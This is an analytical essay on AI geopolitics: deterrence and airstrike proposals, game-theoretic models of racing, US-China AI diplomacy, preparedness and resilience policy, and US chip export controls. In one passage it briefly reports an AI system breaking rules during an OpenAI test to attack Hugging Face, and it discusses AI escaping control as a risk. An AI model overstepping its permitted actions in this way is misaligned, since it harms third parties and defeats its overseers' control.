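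The trigger is also much vaguer than in nuclear deterrence. Radar can detect missiles in flight, but a government using MAIM would have to attack based on what it thinks a rival is about to build. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in any year that a rival is close to superintelligence, and that analysts would raise the alarm nine times in ten if it were close and one time in ten if it were not. They would raise the alarm in about 14 years out of every hundred, and the rival would be close in fewer than five of those. If the government attacked at every alarm, about two-thirds of its attacks would be mistakes.

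*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that mutual deterrence could be stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and can sabotage it. Both conditions could weaken. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) suggests that a state might harden its projects until covert sabotage and cyberattacks no longer worked. Its rival would then have only missiles left, with no intermediate steps of escalation, which the paper calls "dangerously unstable". Even so, the paper sees an advantage in mutual deterrence over a race, because both countries slow down.

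*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answers critics by arguing that states will be tempted to sabotage a threatening project whether or not anyone recommends it, so governments should prepare stabilising measures. This is a fair reply to the charge that the proposal creates the danger. It is less convincing about false alarms, because a government that has published its escalation ladder may feel obliged to follow it.

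### Airstrikes to enforce a halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thinks superintelligence would kill everyone regardless of who built it, so he has no interest in winning the race to build it. In an essay for *Time* in March 2023, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use. If a country outside the agreement built a forbidden cluster, he wrote, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also said that nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent such runs.

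The ban is precaution, but the airstrike is closer to preemption because governments would start a conflict over a machine that doesn't yet exist. Yudkowsky later stressed that he meant states enforcing a treaty and did not support private violence.

Whether striking the data centre makes sense depends on two probabilities. Suppose the strike has probability *w* of starting a nuclear war that kills half of humanity, and leaving the data centre alone has probability *e* of leading to extinction. If the strike completely removes the risk of extinction, it saves lives on average when *e* is more than half of *w*. Yudkowsky puts *e* so high that the strike would be justified on this basis for almost any value of *w*. Somebody who thinks this particular data centre has a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction should refuse if the risk of nuclear war is above 2 per cent. Counting the future generations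 who would never be born strengthens the case for the strike, and the chance that the country rebuilds weakens it.

Yudkowsky would say that the threat matters more than the strike, since a country that believes the threat won't build the cluster. This is true of any deterrent, so much depends on whether foreign leaders believe a president would risk nuclear war over a data center.

### How a forecast can start a race

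Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race is dangerous even if no race is under way, because it encourages people to cut corners on safety and makes other countries look like enemies instead of possible partners.

This can happen in a simple game where two countries each choose whether to restrain their AI development or race. The invented numbers show how much each outcome is worth to the country whose choices are in the left-hand column.

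| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Each country prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome, but it most fears being the only one to hold back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only if neither leaves to chase a hare.

If the rival races with probability *r*, restraint is worth 4(1 − *r*) and racing is worth 3(1 − *r*) + 2*r*, or 3 − *r*. Restraint is better when *r* is below one third.

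Now suppose that both governments put *r* at 0.3. Restraint is worth 2.8 to each and racing 2.7, so both restrain. A respected institute then publishes a forecast that puts the chance of a race at 0.4, and both governments believe it. Restraint is now worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so both race, and each ends up with 2 when it could have had 4. The race the forecast caused then seems to confirm it, or even to show that it was too low.

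A reassuring forecast can also make itself true. If the institute had lowered both governments' estimates of *r* from 0.4 to 0.3, they would have shown restraint and the forecast would have come true. So an analyst who predicts what governments will do may also influence them, and should probably say so. The effect is strong only near the threshold. A government that puts *r* at 0.05 or 0.9 will not change its mind over a shift of 0.1, and officials within real governments disagree about all of these numbers.

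A forecast of when AGI will come can work in a similar way. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that by the end of 2027 a national project could reach a scale of training that an earlier study expected around the end of the decade. Putting the country's chips under one organisation would alone save about a year. A government that believed Aschenbrenner's forecast and built his project could therefore help make the forecast come true.

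### What winning is worth

Supporters of racing can argue that the table is wrong. If superintelligence gives a decisive advantage, racing alone should be worth more than mutual restraint, say 5 instead of 3. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so the forecast no longer matters.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman reply in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that this premise undermines the case for racing. If winning would be decisive, a rival that is falling behind has a strong reason to attack before it loses. A country in a hurry is also more likely to lose control of the AI it is building. If it does win, a small group at home will hold enormous power, which threatens the democracy that the race was meant to protect. They think the two countries really face a trust problem, in which each would prefer to cooperate if it were confident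 that the other would.

In their view, racing is worth less than its supporters think. If racing alone is still worth 3 but a race between both countries is worth only 0.5 to each, restraint is the better choice as long as the chance that the rival races is below two in three.

The disagreement is partly about whether people can control a superintelligence, and evidence about China won't settle that. Someone confident of control will tend to see a prisoner's dilemma, while someone who isn't will tend to see a stag hunt or a contest with no winner.

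### Is China racing?

Aschenbrenner's chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, begins by claiming that China "isn't at all out of the game". In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), ÓhÉigeartaigh found little evidence that the Chinese leadership was racing to build AGI, and argued that the story of a race came mostly from Americans.

Official plans broadly support him. In 2017 China's State Council set a goal for the country to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The goal is ambitious, but it doesn't mention beating America to a superintelligence. The council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about getting factories, hospitals and offices to use AI. It aims for more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027.

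Chinese companies talk differently. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said that AGI is his company's goal, and in September 2025 the head of Alibaba described superintelligence as the destination. Chinese businessmen have the same reasons as American ones to say such things. But Aschenbrenner expects that in America, too, companies will begin the race and the government will join later.

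Chip sales are ambiguous evidence of whether China is racing to reach AGI first. American rules allow Chinese buyers to apply for Nvidia's H200, a processor one tier below the best. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on 20 November 2026 that China was ordering few of them, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A country desperate to reach AGI first might be expected to buy every good chip it could get. Bessent's explanation is that China wants to build up its own chip industry, which could mean either that it isn't in a hurry or that it is preparing for a long race without American suppliers.

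Chinese diplomats call for cooperation. In October 2026 the foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that China and the United States had a responsibility to govern AI together and keep it under human control, according to the state news agency Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). A government that was racing in secret would have every reason to say the same thing. But Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the People's Liberation Army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its opponents do. This is evidence of a military competition, but an army can want faster targeting without wanting superintelligence.

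The public evidence therefore fits a Chinese government that wants AI throughout its economy and army better than one racing to build AGI. That could change quickly, and ÓhÉigeartaigh wrote before the events of 2026. American officials now speak of superintelligence almost daily, and if the game above resembles reality, their counterparts in Beijing will have noticed.

### Would anyone know?

The best reply to the objection that predicting a race helps cause it is that the rival may race anyway. If China has already decided to race, the prediction is correct but doesn't cause the race, and a country that ignores it to avoid provoking China will lose. Nobody can rule out from speeches that China has already decided.

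Hendrycks and colleagues say that militaries want the capabilities a moratorium would forbid, such as hacking, so each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They call such a treaty "toothless" without a way to check compliance, and they are right that governments have no agreed system for this. Inspectors could probably find a very large data centre from its buildings and power demand, but they would find it much harder to tell what a known data centre was computing, or whether researchers had found a way to train a strong model with fewer chips.

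Weak inspections may be enough to reassure an undecided government, however. In the original table, a government that puts the chance of its rival racing at 0.4 will race. If inspectors visit and find nothing, that chance falls below one third and restraint becomes the better choice, provided the inspectors would catch a cheat more than one time in four and never accuse an honest country. A government that is nearly sure of its rival's bad faith needs much better inspections. If it starts at 0.8, the inspectors would have to catch a cheat more than seven times in eight.

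Aschenbrenner and his critics both have an interest in better inspection, because finding a secret Chinese project would greatly strengthen his case and finding none would weaken it.

### After Shenzhen

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included the agreement in its written account of the meeting.

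Contacts resumed under Trump in September 2026. American and Chinese teams discussed AI during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). A few days later Xi visited Washington, where the two leaders agreed to set up a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that, according to the White House, a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would also meet by November. The White House also said both leaders had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), though Xinhua was still using "artificial intelligence" a month later.

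Trump and Xi met again at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November. On the 19th, Xi called for more coordination to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Trump told the same gathering that America opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that officials still had not settled the details of the incident channel, two months after the leaders agreed on it.

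The next day Bessent announced the most specific result, that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation. This goes further than the Biden agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is less firm. The two governments left it out of every written statement they released after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither has explained how it would work or who would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

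The agreement also has little effect on the race, because a country can keep a human in the chain of command and still build superintelligence as fast as possible. Bessent told CNBC that the agreement would not affect the two countries' competition for AI supremacy. Four days earlier, his government had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips.

On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi would write "joint guardrails" for AI. Doing so would be a change for Trump, who has long argued that regulation would help China win. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he gave no details of what the guardrails would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them, or how they would apply in each country.

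## The case for preparedness and ordinary politics

The case for halting depends on whether people could control a superintelligence, and the case for racing depends on what the Chinese government intends. Nobody can settle either question yet. Preparedness, which for Anderson means building the ability to respond after an event, needs much less forecasting because the same measure is often useful in several futures.

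Suppose a hospital can buy a backup system for $1 million, which would save it $4 million if its computers went down. Over the system's lifetime, criminals and floods each have a 15 per cent chance of bringing the computers down. The chance of at least one shutdown is about 28 per cent, so the backup saves $1.1 million on average and is worth buying. If AI agents add another 10 per cent chance, the average saving is $1.4 million. A finance director who thinks the AI risk is imaginary and a head of security who worries about it could therefore both vote for the backup. Even by the head of security's figures, a defence that worked only against AI agents would save only $400,000 on average.

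The best reason not to stake policy on one predicted future is that people can agree on measures that make sense whoever turns out to be right, even though they will probably disagree about AI for years.

### From bombing targets to hospital beds

The sociologist Lakoff and his co-author Stephen Collier trace preparedness to air war. In Nucho's interview *Succeeding through Failure*, Lakoff says that American bombing theorists in the 1930s looked for the "vital arteries" of an enemy's war economy. After the Second World War, US Air Force analysts studied why German factories had kept producing weapons under massive bombing. They found that the factories had spare capacity and could substitute other materials for scarce ones.

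Soviet hydrogen bomb tests led American planners to study how an attack would affect their own country. Collier and Lakoff describe this work in *System Vulnerability and the Problem of National Survival*, published in Limn. Officials stored the details of about 20,000 factories and the 400 largest power stations on computer tape and simulated attacks on them. They could estimate which plants a bomb would destroy, but not how the loss of one supplier would affect other plants. Walmer Strope, a navy analyst, gave Congress the example of a dry dock that might withstand a blast of 50 pounds per square inch but whose power plant could withstand only five, which made the dock's extra strength useless.

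Collier and Lakoff (2008), in *Distributed preparedness*, write that civil defence planners tried to limit federal intervention in local life by working through existing levels of government. These methods later spread to natural disasters, pandemics and infrastructure. Collier and Lakoff (2015), in *Vital Systems Security*, argue that such methods need no extraordinary executive powers, since officials who have planned in advance can manage an emergency as a normal part of constitutional government.

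Preparedness suits threats that insurers can't price. Lakoff (2007), in *Preparing for the Next Emergency*, says it usually deals with events whose probability nobody can calculate. Public health officials had traditionally compared the chance of a disease with the chance of harm from a vaccine. That left them without an agreed method in 1976, when they feared a swine flu epidemic. Lakoff (2008), in *The generic biothreat, or, how we became unprepared*, describes how preparedness then became a norm in public health alongside prevention.

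Some preparedness is still a bet on one future. After Dark Winter, and with war in Iraq approaching, the Bush administration planned to vaccinate up to ten million emergency and health workers against smallpox. If the vaccine killed one person in a million, the programme would kill about ten. If the programme would save 10,000 lives in an attack, it would be expected to save more lives than it took only if the chance of an attack was above one in 1,000. Collier and Lakoff, in *The Problem of Securing Health*, report that the government's expert advisers could not weigh the risks against the benefits because they did not know how likely an attack was. Many hospital staff doubted that one was coming and refused the vaccine because of its risks. Only about 40,000 civilians received it. Extra hospital beds would have been a safer choice because they are useful in any epidemic.

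### AI as a normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for a similar approach to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in control.

"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will spread slowly, because a better model changes little until companies build products with it, other organisations adopt them, and people change how they work. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first power station, electricity had still done little for productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Hospitals also have reason to be careful about adopting AI. One tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases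 in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a survey in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, yet that use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The survey is now old, and software spreads more easily than electric motors. But even with a better model, hospitals still have to test a new tool, train staff to use it and decide who is liable when it fails.

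They reject non-proliferation, meaning policies that limit how many people or states can obtain powerful AI, because the methods are widely known and AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they say that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. A government that wanted to stop the spread would therefore have to keep adding controls, first on model releases and perhaps later on the movement of researchers.

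Concentrating AI in a few companies would also create single points of failure, because an attacker who found a flaw in one model could exploit it in every product built on that model. They compare this to the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They also argue on moral grounds that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

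In their follow-up, Narayanan and Kapoor respond to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts that AI is affecting jobs slowly but thinks its unpredictable abilities justify extraordinary regulation. They call a measure more extraordinary the more it acts on anticipated harm, burdens people who did not cause that harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later reversed the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking. This example shows that governments can misjudge a technology, but it doesn't show that they are misjudging AI. A review in Jotwell, an online law journal, points out that their argument also doesn't count against laws on harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

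Their alternative is resilience, and they sort its policies into four groups:

| Group | Examples | If AI became superintelligent |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening society | Protecting the free press and fair labour markets | Still useful |
| Building knowledge and skill | Research on risks, technical experts in government, transparency rules | Still useful |
| Direct defences | Early warning, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Still useful |
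| Spreading AI widely | Open models, competition, several regulators instead of one | Could make it harder to control |

In 2026 they added specific measures, such as using AI to find security flaws in schools, hospitals and power grids, and improving the screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

The first three groups follow from the argument against betting on one future, but the fourth doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor admit this, and advise governments to pursue the fourth group cautiously and be ready to change course. But nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so a government that changed its mind could not undo earlier releases.

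### The months before a capability spreads

Some AI safety researchers make a narrower argument that doesn't require AI as a whole to spread slowly. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a capability that has spread to a given extent. Adaptive measures can avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. If criminals use cloned voices to rob bank customers, for example, police can pursue the gangs, banks can stop accepting a voice as proof of identity, and victims can get refunds.

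Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in 2025 that some time usually passes between the first company reaching a dangerous capability and almost anyone being able to get it. She calls this period an "adaptation buffer" and wants governments to use it to prepare.

Suppose hospitals need 18 months to protect themselves against a new kind of attack, but the capability spreads after six, leaving them exposed for 12 months. If they halve the time they need, the exposure falls to three months. If companies instead hold the capability back for another six months, the exposure falls to six months. Delay and preparation therefore work together, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time.

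But their claim that public models are only months behind counts against resilience as well as against non-proliferation, because having a defence is not enough if the people who need it are slow to use it. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows. Nearly two months later the WannaCry worm used the same flaw to disrupt about a third of the NHS trusts in England, many of which had not installed the fix.

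### The best-prepared country in the world

In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index with the Economist Intelligence Unit. They scored 195 countries on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The United States came first with 83.5 out of 100, and New Zealand came 35th with 54. In late February 2020 President Trump cited the ranking at a press conference on the coronavirus.

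By the end of 2021 Covid-19 had killed about 820,000 Americans, or nearly 2,500 per million people, and about 50 New Zealanders, or 10 per million. The comparison is a little unfair because New Zealand is a remote group of islands that could close its borders. But the index measured what a country had, such as laboratories and plans, and was a poor guide to whether its leaders would use them and its people would cooperate. Its compilers had warned that no country was fully prepared, and they ranked the United States 175th for access to health care.

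Other studies disagree about how well such scores predict pandemic outcomes. Thomas Bollyky and colleagues (2022) compared 177 countries and found that preparedness scores had no meaningful link with infection rates, whereas trust in government and in other people did. Jorge Ledesma and colleagues (2023), including researchers who had worked on the index, adjusted for age and unreported deaths and found that countries with higher scores generally had fewer excess deaths, though the United States was an exception. Together, these studies suggest that preparation helps but that a high score does not guarantee a good outcome.

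Lakoff told Nucho that "preparedness succeeds even when it fails", because officials usually respond to a failure with more exercises and assessments. They find it harder to deal with causes outside their plans, such as inequality and distrust.

Adams, Murphy and Clarke object that in global health, preparing for a future event can displace the work of preventing disease. A stockpile of antiviral drugs does nothing for a village that needs clean water. A good local clinic serves both purposes, but the two compete when money is short. AI companies gain if they do little to make their models safer and hospitals pay for stronger defences instead. Narayanan and Kapoor count it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies. Governments could answer this objection by taxing the companies to pay for the defences.

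Protecting a system can also harm the people who keep it running. An essay for the American Social Science Research Council traces the category of "essential worker" to Cold War planning and argues that the category itself became a source of risk during the pandemic. The government's list of essential workers included slaughterhouse workers. In April and May 2020, American health officials counted about 16,000 infections and 86 deaths among workers at meat and poultry plants.

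### How fast is too fast?

Preparedness takes time, and AI may improve faster than institutions can adapt. If the length of the tasks that AI models can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year, while a hospital may need several years to replace its records system. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, so against misuse they rely on AI helping defenders more than attackers. For years, defenders have benefited from free tools that find software flaws far faster than people can, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. But they benefit only if they fix the flaws they find, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves worry about schools, hospitals and small government agencies.

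They also expect an AI system to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones, and say that a system that broke rules to reach its goal would be immediately shut down and redesigned. The Hugging Face attack is evidence against this, and against their view that the risks come primarily from deployment, because it happened during a test that OpenAI's staff did not stop at the first alert. But Hugging Face's customers lost little, and its ordinary security worked fairly well, though a small hospital might not have coped with the same attack.

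Preparedness does not help with a catastrophe that nobody survives. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI escaping control and causing a catastrophe is a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and research could establish whether it is. They compare it with asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then settled the question. The comparison is a good reason to fund research, but the astronomers knew which measurements they needed, and nobody knows this for superintelligence.

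Fast progress is also a problem for supporters of non-proliferation, because a government has little time to write and enforce a ban if capabilities spread within months. Narayanan and Kapoor's better defence is that many resilience measures can start now, before anyone knows which capability comes next. They admit that governments have done little of this. Legislatures, agencies and local bodies would have to work together, which American institutions do badly, so presidential orders look tempting.

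Some evidence would show that AI is spreading too fast for this approach. Narayanan and Kapoor call the adoption rate a key metric. Their forecast that AI will take decades to spread would look wrong if a new survey found that generative AI accounted for a quarter of working hours, and hospitals, courts and power companies were using it for important decisions before regulators had examined it. In cybersecurity, researchers could compare how long attackers take to exploit a newly discovered flaw with how long small organisations take to fix it. If attackers remained faster and losses kept rising in places where governments had paid for better defences, that would be strong evidence that resilience can't keep up. In places without that spending, rising losses might show only that nobody had prepared.

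## Do forecasts drive policy? US export controls on AI chips

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that governments can keep powerful AI from spreading. The United States has tried to do so since October 2022 by limiting sales of the chips that companies use to train it. American officials have justified these limits by what China might do with more capable AI. They have tightened or loosened the limits about ten times, usually giving a public reason. Each change has a date, so anyone can check whether it followed a new forecast, a round of trade talks or a visit from a chief executive. The chip controls are therefore a good test of whether forecasts drive policy or are only cited to justify it.

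### A law for what might happen

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which goods American companies need a licence to export. It works under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, in which Congress told the government to restrict goods that would add significantly to another country's military potential and so harm American security. Officials can therefore restrict chip exports because of what a buyer might do with the chips, without showing that anyone has misused them.

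Congress also let BIS issue rules without first publishing a draft and waiting for comments. Agencies often reserve such "interim final rules" for emergencies (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*), but BIS has issued most of its main chip rules this way.

US export controls once depended on a declared emergency. When an older statute lapsed in August 2001, President George W. Bush declared a national emergency so that the controls could continue under a law meant for unusual foreign threats. The emergency was largely the lack of a statute, but presidents renewed it every year for 17 years, until Congress passed a new statute in 2018. Contrary to what securitisation theory would lead us to expect, officials who wanted to restrict AI chips four years later did not have to persuade anyone to accept an exceptional measure, because export controls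 were already ordinary.

### "As large of a lead as possible"

On 16 September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States would no longer settle for staying a couple of generations ahead of its rivals in key technologies. For advanced chips, he wanted "as large of a lead as possible". He gave no date by which the lead would matter, so it is hard to say what would prove him wrong.

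Three weeks later BIS began requiring licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the machines for making them. It justified the rule by saying China was using such chips to build advanced weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. These are mostly claims about the present. OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November, so public excitement about chatbots can't have caused the rule.

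Forecasts may still have mattered, because specialists had noticed the progress earlier. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the median date for a general AI moved several years closer in the spring of 2022. But the idea for the controls was older. Saif Khan, a researcher at Georgetown University who later worked in the Biden administration, had proposed limits on chips and chipmaking tools by early 2021. He argued that nobody can train advanced AI without advanced chips, which is a reason to want a lead whenever general AI arrives, or even if it never does.

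Companies adapted to the rule quickly. Nvidia, the American firm that designs most AI chips, sold China the H800, a version of its H100 with slower links to other chips. BIS extended the rule to chips like the H800 in October 2023, again describing them as "critical for military advantage". Nvidia then designed the H20, which has much less computing power but plenty of fast memory, so it is good at running trained models.

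Chinese companies also rented access to chips they could not buy. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand suddenly became some of the largest importers of AI chips because data centres there were selling computing time to Chinese customers.

By December 2024 the official reasons had changed a little, and slowing China's AI had become a purpose in itself, alongside keeping the country from getting particular weapons. BIS added limits on high-speed memory, and the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' summary, *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, describes the aim as delaying China's advanced AI and impairing its chip industry.

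The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published five days before leaving office in January 2025, went furthest. About 18 close allies could buy chips freely, most other countries faced caps, and countries under an American arms embargo remained shut out. BIS also controlled the unpublished "weights" of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Weights are the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model. Companies had released few models that large, if any, so BIS was plainly regulating systems it expected to appear.

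Ben Buchanan, who had advised Biden on AI, told the journalist Ezra Klein in March 2025 that he expected extraordinarily capable systems within a couple of years, probably during Trump's presidency. So at least one senior AI policy official had a forecast similar to those of the laboratories, although BIS justified the rule mainly by citing weapons, hacking and surveillance.

The controls are hard to place in Anderson's scheme. They limit an existing trade, which looks like precaution if we judge by what the government does. But officials want the limits so that America can keep building AI, and they justify them as a way to stay ahead in a race.

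### Amodei's date and Huang's customers

Later that January the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that did well against American ones, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day. Some people concluded that the controls had failed. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, disagreed in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025).

Amodei estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of AI falls about fourfold a year. DeepSeek had come close to American models seven to ten months older, at roughly the cost this trend would predict. Laboratories spend the savings on larger training runs, so the cost of training the best model keeps rising. He expected that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would need millions of chips and most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.

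Amodei's case for the controls rests on that number and that date. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 chips, some of which were legal when Nvidia sold them. Smugglers can move tens of thousands of chips, but he thought they could hardly move millions. If the controls hold, only America and its allies will have such AI for a while, and their lead might last because AI can help build better AI. If the controls fail, China will have it too, and he feared that China would put more of its effort into military uses. He also wanted BIS to ban the H20.

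Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, argued the opposite. Radar Online's *Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's Boast* (2026) reports his argument that selling to China keeps customers there dependent on American technology, whereas a ban encourages China to develop rival products. Chinese programmers write software for Nvidia's chips and would find it expensive to switch. Sales also pay for Nvidia's research, and a ban leaves Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, without competitors in that market.

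Both men have a commercial interest. Anthropic gains if its Chinese rivals are short of chips, while Nvidia gains by selling them more. Amodei denied that he wanted the controls in order to avoid competition. Either could be sincere, so it is more useful to examine what their arguments depend on.

Much depends on when the lead will matter. Suppose that if America sells chips to China, China always has half as much computing power as America. If America bans the sales, China starts with a tenth as much, but its own chipmakers then gain 30 per cent a year on America. (The numbers are invented.)

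| Years until AGI | China's computing power if America sells | China's computing power if America bans sales |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% of America's | 17% |
| 6 | 50% | 48% |
| 10 | 50% | 138% |

Someone who believes Amodei's date should support banning chip sales to China, while someone who expects AGI in the 2040s has a reason to allow them. But the argument for selling fails at every date if Chinese chipmakers would have grown just as fast without a ban. There is good evidence that Beijing wanted its own chip industry anyway. It set up a national chip fund in 2014 and added a third round worth about $47 billion in May 2024. The controls probably still helped Chinese chipmakers, because they gave Chinese companies that preferred Nvidia a reason to buy from Huawei. The controls may also have convinced Beijing that it was in a race.

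So a forecast should matter to this policy, because a government that changed its estimate of when AGI will arrive would have good reason to change the controls.

### What the H20 bought

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, because the chips might end up in "a supercomputer in China". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just attended a dinner at Trump's Florida club, and NPR had reported that the White House had dropped its plan to restrict the chip. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge because of the requirement.

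In July the government reversed its decision on the H20. The chip was the same, and no forecast had changed enough in three months to explain the reversal. But in April China had also begun to require licences for exports of rare earth magnets, and some car factories had to stop work for lack of them. In June Bessent, the Treasury secretary, told senators that the government was not exchanging chips for rare earths. In July he called the H20 ban a "negotiating chip", and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the government had put the H20 into the trade deal over magnets. Lutnick also repeated Huang's argument that America should sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology.

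The following month Trump announced that Nvidia and a smaller rival, AMD, would pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from these sales. The payments did not reduce any danger the chips had posed in April. The 2018 Act also forbids the government from charging a fee for a licence application.

Trade explains several other changes. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, which it said would have "stifled American innovation" and harmed relations with dozens of countries. Trump was in Saudi Arabia that day, starting a Gulf tour on which he and his hosts announced large data centres full of American chips. Four months later BIS extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. China tightened its rare earth rules, Trump and Xi met in South Korea, and in November the United States suspended the new restrictions for a year.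 BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) took effect on 9 November 2026, ten days before Trump and Xi spoke at the summit in Shenzhen, and prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027.

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, in return for a 25 per cent share for the government. He promised conditions that would preserve "strong National Security". By BIS's measure, the H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20. In January 2026 BIS issued a rule under which it reviews applications case by case, an outside laboratory tests the chips, and China may receive at most half as many chips as American customers.

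On the same day as Trump's announcement, federal prosecutors in Texas revealed charges against a network that had smuggled H100s and H200s to China. The US attorney warned that whoever controls these chips will control AI, and whoever controls AI "will control the future". The government invoked a threatening future to prosecute people for supplying a chip that the president was agreeing to sell. A defender could say that licensed sales, unlike smuggling, let officials choose the buyers. But it is odd to sell the chips at all if they do determine who controls the future.

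Few H200s seem to have gone to China. American officials said in July 2026 that exports had been minimal, and Bessent was still saying in November that China was ordering few. Beijing had discouraged companies from buying them. The low sales are a problem for Lutnick's argument about addiction, which depends on Chinese companies buying the chips.

### The rule of November 2026

On 15 November 2026 BIS announced a new rule on renting chips, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will provide a "significant volume" of computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. BIS also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees an unacceptable risk that buyers will pass chips on. The purpose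 is to stop companies in embargoed countries from training "advanced SI models", which could help them make weapons of mass destruction, spy on computer networks, steal algorithms or spread disinformation.

"SI" is short for "super intelligence", the government's new term for AI, so its use throughout the rule doesn't show that officials acted on a forecast of superintelligence. BIS gives no dates for the dangers it lists, and most of them resemble the ones listed in the Biden administration's rules.

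The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that the threshold for a significant volume equals about 750 H100s. That is far fewer than the millions of chips in Amodei's forecast, but enough to be useful. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s, so a customer with 750 chips could finish that run in roughly five months. The limit applies across linked data centres, so a company trying to get around it would have to rent from several unconnected ones, and BIS would have to detect this to enforce the limit.

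BIS exempted the "commercial recommender systems" that shops and social media companies use, because they don't pose the same threat. The exemption suits businesses on both sides, but a chip used to recommend videos can also train a model, so the exemption relies on the data centre knowing what its customer is doing. In the same rule, BIS formally cancelled the Diffusion Rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that this included the control on model weights, which a government worried mainly about future models would probably have kept.

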